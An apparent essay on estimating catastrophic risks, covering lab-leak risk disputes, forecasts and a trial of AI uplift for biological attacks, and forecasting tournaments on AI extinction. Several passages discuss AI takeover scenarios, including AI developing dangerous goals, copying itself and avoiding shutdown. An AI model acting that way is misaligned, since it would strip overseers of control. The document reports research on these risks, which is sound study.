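1. **Infection.** US laboratories with permission to handle the most dangerous pathogens reported 4 infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is 0.2% per laboratory-year.
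2. **Escape.** A simulation of one infected worker gave a 10% to 20% chance that a transmissible flu virus would spread widely. Simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. Multiplying by 0.2% gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
3. **Deaths.** Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. If the virus killed between 1% and 60% of those infected, between 17 million and 1.6 billion people would die.

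Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. They printed the lowest death toll from a pandemic as 2 million, but their inputs give 17 million. Their estimate of 2,000 expected deaths also requires a toll of about 20 million, so they seem to have dropped a zero. A later summary, which *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes, repeats the 2 million.

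They also used a second set of data from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose level 3 laboratories had 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 per 100 full-time worker-years. This raises the estimated chance of a pandemic to between 0.05% and 0.6% per worker-year. For a laboratory with ten full-time workers, the second set of data implies 50 times as many infections as the first, so the infection rate was very uncertain even before anyone challenged it.

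### Once in 33 billion years

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) replied that general accident statistics do not reflect the precautions in his laboratory. He began with a lower infection rate and then reduced the risk six times. The table compares his inputs with Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures per worker-year.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Factor between them |
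|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per worker-year, before special precautions | 1 in 100 | below 1 in 70,000 | 700 |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | no reduction | divide by 10 | 10 |
| Vaccination of workers | no reduction | divide by 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | no reduction | divide by 5 | 5 |
| Chance that an infection spreads, before special precautions | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% | 1 |
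| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | no reduction | divide by 100 | 100 |
| Quarantine | no reduction | divide by 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | no reduction | divide by 2 | 2 |
| **Chance of escape per worker-year** | **0.05% to 0.6%** | **2.5 × 10⁻¹³ to 3 × 10⁻¹²** | **2 billion** |

Ten people had access to Fouchier's laboratory, so his highest estimate per worker amounts to one escape from the laboratory every 33 billion years. His estimate and Lipsitch and Inglesby's differ by a factor of 2 billion per worker-year but 40 million per laboratory-year, because Lipsitch and Inglesby's two sets of data are inconsistent with each other.

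Most of the gap comes from four numbers. Fouchier's starting rate accounts for a factor of 700, and three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) together account for a further factor of 100,000. He acknowledged that nobody had measured how well the individual safety measures work, and described the factor of 10 as an assumption. He used clinical studies for the effects of vaccines and drugs on infection, which contribute only a factor of 14.

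In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed nearly every row. Fouchier had noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus, and concluded that the rate for viruses was below 1 in 2,044 per laboratory-year. But the zero-failure bound is 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is barely below Lipsitch and Inglesby's original estimate of 0.2%. Fouchier's figure of 1 in 70,000 has the same problem, and it also counts everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, however little time they spent there.

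They thought the vaccine and drug reductions counted the same protection twice, since many workers in the accident statistics already had vaccines and prompt treatment. They argued that clinical data supported a 5- to 8-fold reduction in the amount of virus a treated worker would pass on, not a 100-fold reduction.

Quarantine works only if somebody notices the exposure. If staff miss one exposure in ten, and quarantine cuts transmission a hundredfold in the other nine, the overall reduction is only about ninefold. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited three accidents in 2014 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless. One such mistake bypasses the cabinets, the vaccinations and the quarantine together. This is a common-cause failure, like the flood at Fukushima, and Fouchier's multiplication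 does not account for it.

They also applied Ord and colleagues' argument about model error. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning is wrong, and the risk would then be 0.01% per laboratory-year, the overall risk is about 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year, which is 3,000 times his highest figure.

Fouchier was right that ordinary laboratories are a poor comparison for his own. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that the risk estimate for his laboratory should be lower, and left impartial assessors to decide by how much. Lipsitch and Inglesby's own estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but a rate of one escape in 33 billion years is not believable for any place where people work.

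The two sides also disagreed about whether the altered virus would be dangerous to people. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well and kill fewer people than his critics assumed. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that he had earlier called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Their better argument was that if Fouchier was right, the research would also have smaller benefits. If only a quarter of such strains were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall by a factor of four, but three out of four warnings based on the research would be false alarms.

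### What Gryphon Scientific would and would not quantify

The National Institutes of Health commissioned an independent assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports that the contract was worth $1.1 million. Gryphon used fault trees to model laboratory accidents and simulations to model the outbreaks that might follow, and it interviewed laboratory staff to fill gaps in the data.

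Gryphon's results, which appear in NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), were mostly comparisons. For example, a worker handling pandemic flu at biosafety level 3 was a tenth as likely to cause an infection as one handling seasonal flu at level 2. Gryphon also found that a strain that spread like pandemic flu and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits it considered was less dangerous than the 1918 flu virus.

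But Gryphon would not say whether the ferret experiments had produced such a strain, because it thought no one could predict how a virus would spread through a city from how it spread between caged ferrets. This was one of the main disputes between Fouchier and his critics, and it remained unresolved.

Gryphon also declined to estimate the probability of theft or sabotage. It calculated that the danger would equal that of accidents if someone took a virus and secretly infected the public once every 50 to 200 years. These infections could be much rarer than accidents and still pose the same danger because nobody would be watching the victims for symptoms. Gryphon compared this rate with past incidents and concluded that security deserved as much attention as accident prevention. For the misuse of published research, it only listed which methods were already public and who might be able to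 use them.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* later used the full report to derive a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in the United States causes a pandemic. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four, assuming a quarter of the research is American, to get 0.016% to 0.8% per year worldwide.

If each of the 18 American projects that the funding pause might have covered counted as one laboratory, Lipsitch and Inglesby's method would give about 0.2% to 2% per year, 18 to 90 times the American range from Gryphon's report. Fouchier's method would give at most 1 in 2 billion, tens of thousands of times below the bottom of Gryphon's range. The comparison is rough because the projects differed, but it puts Gryphon's estimate much closer to the critics' than to Fouchier's. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*,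 Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), two of Gryphon's staff, called for the research that better estimates would need.

### Forecasts of AI-assisted attacks

Estimating the risk of deliberate attacks requires a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, what steps they would take, and what stands in their way. One obstacle is a lack of expertise, some of which attackers might get from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Uplift is the resulting increase in how often attackers try, how often they succeed, or how much damage they do.

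No AI-assisted epidemic is on record, so the Forecasting Research Institute used expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine experts' probability estimates. Its 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

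The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. If mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger protections on AI models were also in place, the median fell to about 0.4%.

Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters in the institute's earlier tournament had also underestimated AI progress.

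Estimates of the risk did not, however, move towards 1.5%. When the institute surveyed another panel of 30 generalist forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025, the median for 2028 was again 0.3%. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe this survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. It counted both accidents and attacks, and included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panels and questions differed, and the virology test was only one of the original conditions, but the result is still a reason not to treat 1.5% as what experts believed once AI had passed the test.

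The estimates behind the median also varied widely. A quarter of the second panel gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Events will not settle this disagreement soon, because ten years without such an epidemic would be likely whether the annual risk was 0.3% or 1.5%. The base rate is also disputed, because it depends on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. If it did, one such event in the past 50 years would suggest a rate of about 2% per year.

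### A trial with 153 novices

An experiment can test one part of the threat model much sooner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off.

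The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is far too small to be statistically significant.

AI may still have helped. A significance test checks whether the results are compatible with no uplift, while a confidence interval gives the full range of uplifts compatible with them. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so AI may have made no difference. But it excludes 5, so the trial is strong evidence against a fivefold uplift for these people with these models.

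If the success rate without AI was exactly 6.6% and AI had tripled it, about 15 of the 77 people with AI would be expected to succeed, and the chance of seeing 4 or fewer successes would be about 3 in 10,000. The true bound is looser than this suggests, because the 6.6% is a rough estimate based on five successes among 76 people.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper end matches that of the first interval by coincidence). They also estimated an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but other evidence also suggests a small benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages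 the researchers tracked, although both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial was too small to provide much information about modest uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Lowering the upper bound from 2.62 to 1.5 would take about 730 people in each group, if both groups succeeded about 6% of the time.

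### Who and what the bound covers

The bound applies to mid-2025 models, and most of the models in the trial were older than GPT-5, which participants could use only for the last two weeks. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that hindered participants, and novices may get better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

We also learn little from the trial about skilled users. Someone who already has a 40% chance of success can improve it by at most a factor of 2.5, which is within the trial's bound. Going from 40% to 80% would be a gain of 40 percentage points, while the bound limits a novice who starts at 6.6% to about 17%, a gain of about 10 points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions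 and can judge the answers. Anthropic reported that year that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning exercise when they used its Claude Mythos Preview model and 0.37 when they had only the internet. Even their best plans were not fully workable, and Anthropic was testing its own product on written plans, not laboratory work.

The distinction between work on paper and work in the laboratory matters for novices too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that, on eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. For novices in the laboratory, the review still relies on Hong and colleagues' trial.

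An attacker would also need more than laboratory skill. The trial provided equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and it could not measure whether AI would lead more people to try. If ten times as many people tried and the success rate stayed the same, there would be ten times as many successes, but this kind of trial would not detect the increase.

Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the results. The panel expected AI to help far more than it did, with a median forecast of a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. The generalist forecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%, while the virologists predicted 30% and 40%. After 65 panel members learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

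This small change fits the panel's view of how much laboratory skill matters. When asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the panel raised its median estimate of the outbreak risk only to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore about double the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker would still have to complete the other steps.

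The panel expected slow progress. Its median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. A new trial of the same size could not reliably distinguish either rate from the 2025 results.

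## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a study of threats to humanity, from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants and 172 questions on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half of the participants were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The others were experts on particular risks or on existential risk in general. The institute wanted to see whether the two groups could change each other's minds, and whether people's accuracy on short-term questions was related to their views on long-term risks.

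### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people once the answers are known, which doesn't work for a question about human extinction by 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term events that can stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find. The tournament that Karger and Tetlock then helped to run rewarded forecasters for other things as well as accuracy.

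Participants had an incentive to forecast accurately on questions that would resolve by 2030. They could also win prizes for good written arguments, ideally ones that would make other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament had four stages to give those arguments a chance to spread. Participants forecast alone, then in a team of only superforecasters or only experts, then in a mixed team, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

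The organisers used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Participants gave their own probability and predicted the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts. Those who predicted these medians most accurately got the highest scores. Suppose a participant believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but predicts a median of 0.4% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so she would score almost perfectly, whatever the true risk is.

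The method relies on the idea that people who understand how others reason are also better forecasters. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, notes some evidence of this for short-range questions, but it is unclear whether it extends to long-range ones. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their high scores may partly reflect how well they know each other.

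### Where the two groups disagreed

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as AI reducing the human population to below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts, including those of the 20% of each group with the highest reciprocal scores.

| | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
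|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29 or 30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters (16) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| Top-scoring AI experts (5) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The ratio between the groups' estimates was largest where the probabilities were smallest. The AI experts' median for extinction was 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times for 2030. The top scorers were less worried than the rest of their group, which would support the lower estimates if reciprocal scores indicate long-range accuracy, but only five AI experts were top scorers.

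The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, only a fifth of the chance they gave AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports that, for all causes combined, the superforecasters' median forecasts were 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, while the experts' were 20% and 6%.

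Superforecasters gave a 0.0043% chance of extinction by 2100 from non-human causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. That is about a twentieth of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' probable upper bound of 1 in 87,000 per year, which comes to 0.09% over the same 78 years. There is no comparable bound for AI.

Much of the argument about AI concerned whether it could kill everyone. Participants who gave low estimates pointed to the logistics, the millions of people in very remote places, and the defences humans would put up. Those who gave high estimates named engineered viruses, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible methods, and argued that AI might only need to succeed once. The teams also argued about whether advanced AI would arrive in time to matter, whether it would have a motive to harm people, and whether people would give it control of critical systems.

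Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour in general) arrives by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who responded raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which narrowed the gap from about ninefold to sixfold.

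The two groups also disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when the organisers asked them, in the final survey, to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything on these risks yet. Presumably they thought AI risk was smaller than nuclear risk but more neglected.

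Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they are unlikely to be proven wrong soon. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

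The tournament also faced practical obstacles. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement gave dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. One participant recalled waiting over a week for replies from his mostly anonymous teammates and forgetting the details in the meantime. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

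### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including four about AI. Three used standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 review.

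| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios in the last column would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. One piece of evidence would favour the experts by only 2 or 4 to 1.

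The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

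Across all 38 questions, the tournament's most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public was much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. As Jewson showed for the Brier score, a forecast of zero does well on a rare event until the event happens. A good record for the "no change" rule is therefore no evidence that catastrophes are impossible.

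The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median removes errors in opposite directions but not an error that nearly everyone makes, which is why combining forecasts did not correct the superforecasters' mistake about AI.

### Whom to trust about 2100

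The institute had hoped to use these results to judge the long-range forecasts. If the most accurate participants had all given low estimates of extinction risk, that would have been a reason to believe the low estimates. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Forecasting skill may still matter for long-range questions. All the participants were fairly capable, and 38 questions measure small differences in skill poorly. If skill accounted for only 30% of the variation in measured accuracy and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and views on risk would appear as about 0.22 (0.4 × √0.3), which would be easy to miss. Even so, the short-run record gives readers little help in choosing between the groups.

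Superforecasters' older record does not settle the matter either. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) say that superforecasting research required questions that resolve quickly and was never meant to estimate the chances of extreme events. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser to argue that nobody knows whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones.

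A reader who can't tell which group is right can average their estimates. With equal weights, the two medians for extinction from AI by 2100 average 1.7%. Putting 90% of the weight on the superforecasters gives 0.64%, and putting 90% on the experts gives 2.7%. The higher estimate strongly affects the average even when it gets little weight, for the same reason that a small chance of a flaw dominated the risk in Ord and colleagues' example.

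### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more strongly. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group consisted of 11 experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, discussed it online and in video calls, and looked for the sources of their disagreement.

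Their main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that leaves the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence was due to persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because the public and policymakers had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

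The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would usually be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute uses invented figures to illustrate a fairly good crux. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. She will lower her risk estimate to 6.2% if the event happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her current 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25), because if she expected her estimate to fall on average, she should already have lowered it.

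This limits how much convergence anyone can expect in advance. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress on most AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were weaker cruxes. The concerned group cared most about research on keeping AI under human control, while the sceptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies or harmful power-seeking in practice.

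Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides also agreed that powerful AI was likely. Sceptics put a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, on AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed much more about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

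These differences reflected broader views of the world. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from the fact that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

The groups came closest to agreeing on a longer-term and broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. If the sceptics' 0.12% risk by 2100 continued at the same rate, it would reach only about 1.5% in a thousand years, so they must expect the danger to grow or think most of it comes from harms short of permanent collapse.

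The study had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how common these views are. It suggests that more discussion of the same kind would not have brought the groups much closer. It also found some agreement about how policy should respond to the risk estimates. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance.

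### Asking for very small probabilities

It is unclear whether answers such as 0.0001% reflect what people believe. The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public, whose answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds instead of percentages. A difference of that size would turn an estimate of 2% into 1 in 50 million.

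An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected a smaller effect on experts, many of whom had already formed an opinion, and on superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. But a much smaller effect could still matter, since even a tenfold change in superforecasters' answers would exceed their disagreement with the AI experts over extinction by 2100. Readers also disagreed about the cause, because both the odds format and the examples of very unlikely events may have influenced people.

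Format also affects how people read probabilities. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20 people" more alarming than the equivalent "5%". This fits the survey result, because people who find odds more alarming would need longer odds to express the same low level of concern, but it can hardly explain a factor of a million. For risks below 1%, the paper suggests frequencies with a fixed denominator, such as 2 in 100,000 and 50 in 100,000. These are easier to compare than 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,000, where the larger denominator means the smaller risk.

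The usual tools for drawing out probabilities also work badly for rare events. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes the problems that specialists in cancer of the oesophagus had with three of them:

- On a line marked 0, 0.5 and 1, they had little to guide them and tended to space their marks in a visually pleasing way.
- When the researchers asked them to imagine 100 patients with certain characteristics, they found it difficult or impossible, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands.
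- Lotteries, which resemble the equivalent bet test in the Canadian analysts' course, often described situations so rare or unethical that the specialists could not imagine them.

A bet on human extinction would be stranger still, because nobody could collect the winnings.

A logarithmic scale spreads out small probabilities. *The Improbability Scale* proposes −log₁₀(p), which is 0 for a certain event and rises by 1 each time the probability falls tenfold. It also gives familiar events for comparison, some of which appear below alongside the tournament's forecasts.

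| Event | Probability | Value on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, AI experts | 3% | 1.5 |
| AI extinction by 2100, superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.4 |
| A person's birthday falling tomorrow | 0.27% | 2.6 |
| AI extinction by 2030, AI experts | 0.02% | 3.7 |
| Being struck by lightning within a year | about 0.0004% | 5.4 |
| A royal flush in the next five cards | 0.00015% | 5.8 |
| AI extinction by 2030, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 6.0 |

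The median superforecaster thus considered extinction from AI by 2030 slightly less likely than being dealt a royal flush. A forecaster who finds that comparison absurd has a reason to reconsider the estimate. An interviewer could also ask for the power of ten first and then for an exact figure. But *The Improbability Scale* proposed a way to explain risks to the public, and it does not show that such a scale makes forecasts more accurate. The reference events could also shift answers towards their own probabilities, as the examples may have done in the public survey.

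Forecasts can be checked for consistency without waiting for a disaster. Superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and non-human causes add up to 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Medians don't have to sum to the overall median, and some forecasters may have had other causes in mind. Still, a gap of that size suggests the estimates for individual causes are only rough.

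In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute named better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of five topics for future research, and its 2025 review still listed them as future work. Until someone tests these methods against rare events with known frequencies, the difference between 0.001% and 0.0001% in a forecast deserves little weight.

### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, produced much higher estimates. It surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and revise their answers, in this case over three rounds. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the five years to late 2030, and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as usual.

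| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. By contrast, the tournament's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and its superforecasters gave 0.01%. The figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the experts' estimate and 2,000 times the superforecasters' estimate.

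Most of that comparison is meaningless, because the two studies defined "catastrophe" differently. In the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. In the Delphi study, it only had to cause 1 million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-wide harm to something like democracy or privacy. A single cyberattack as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage in 2005, would qualify.

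The thresholds are not equivalent either. American regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths about 100 times as bad as a loss of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds might not match and that the experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks could mostly reflect expensive cyberattacks, so it should not be read as a 21% chance of a million deaths.

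Each expert rated the severity only of risks in their own area of expertise, so any one figure may be based on fewer than 272 people's ratings. Specialists may know a risk best, but many of them probably chose the subject because it worried them. The tournament had a similar problem with its AI experts, but it could at least compare their forecasts with those of superforecasters.

The response format may also have raised the estimates. The experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea how bad a risk is might put 20% on each level, including catastrophe. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among listed categories tend towards equal shares. This could help explain why such different risks received fairly similar figures.

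Saeri and colleagues then averaged the answers, whereas the tournament's figures are medians. A minority of high estimates can raise an average much more than a median. If 80 out of 100 experts say 2% and the other 20 say 60%, the average is 13.6% but the median is 2%.

These problems matter less for ranking the risks, which was the study's main purpose, because the study used the same format for every risk. But the ranking is still imprecise. The 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) overlap, so the study doesn't establish which is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The intervals also show only how much the average might vary with a different sample of experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth.

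The Delphi forecasts have an advantage over forecasts of extinction because they can be tested soon. Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that catastrophes are likely to be correlated. However, correlation does not change the expected number of risks that cause catastrophic harm. The average forecasts are at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks and at least 5% for the other six. If these averages are well calibrated, the expected number by late 2030 is at least 2.1, although one event could count under several risks. To check this, someone would still have to decide how much of a $100 billion loss was due to AI.

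## The proposal to report belief and plausibility instead of one probability

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differ so widely, even among experts, that some critics want governments to disregard them. Others want experts to keep giving estimates, but in a form that shows how little evidence they have.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that policymakers should disregard estimates of existential risk from AI. A government that restricts AI has to justify this to those who lose by it, such as companies that rely on freely available models. If the justification is a probability, someone must be able to explain where the number came from. Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to do that, and think all three fail for extinction from AI.

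- **Induction** starts from similar past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these cases reveal nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
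- **Deduction** starts from a reliable model. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the main unknowns are technical progress and governance, which nobody can model like that.
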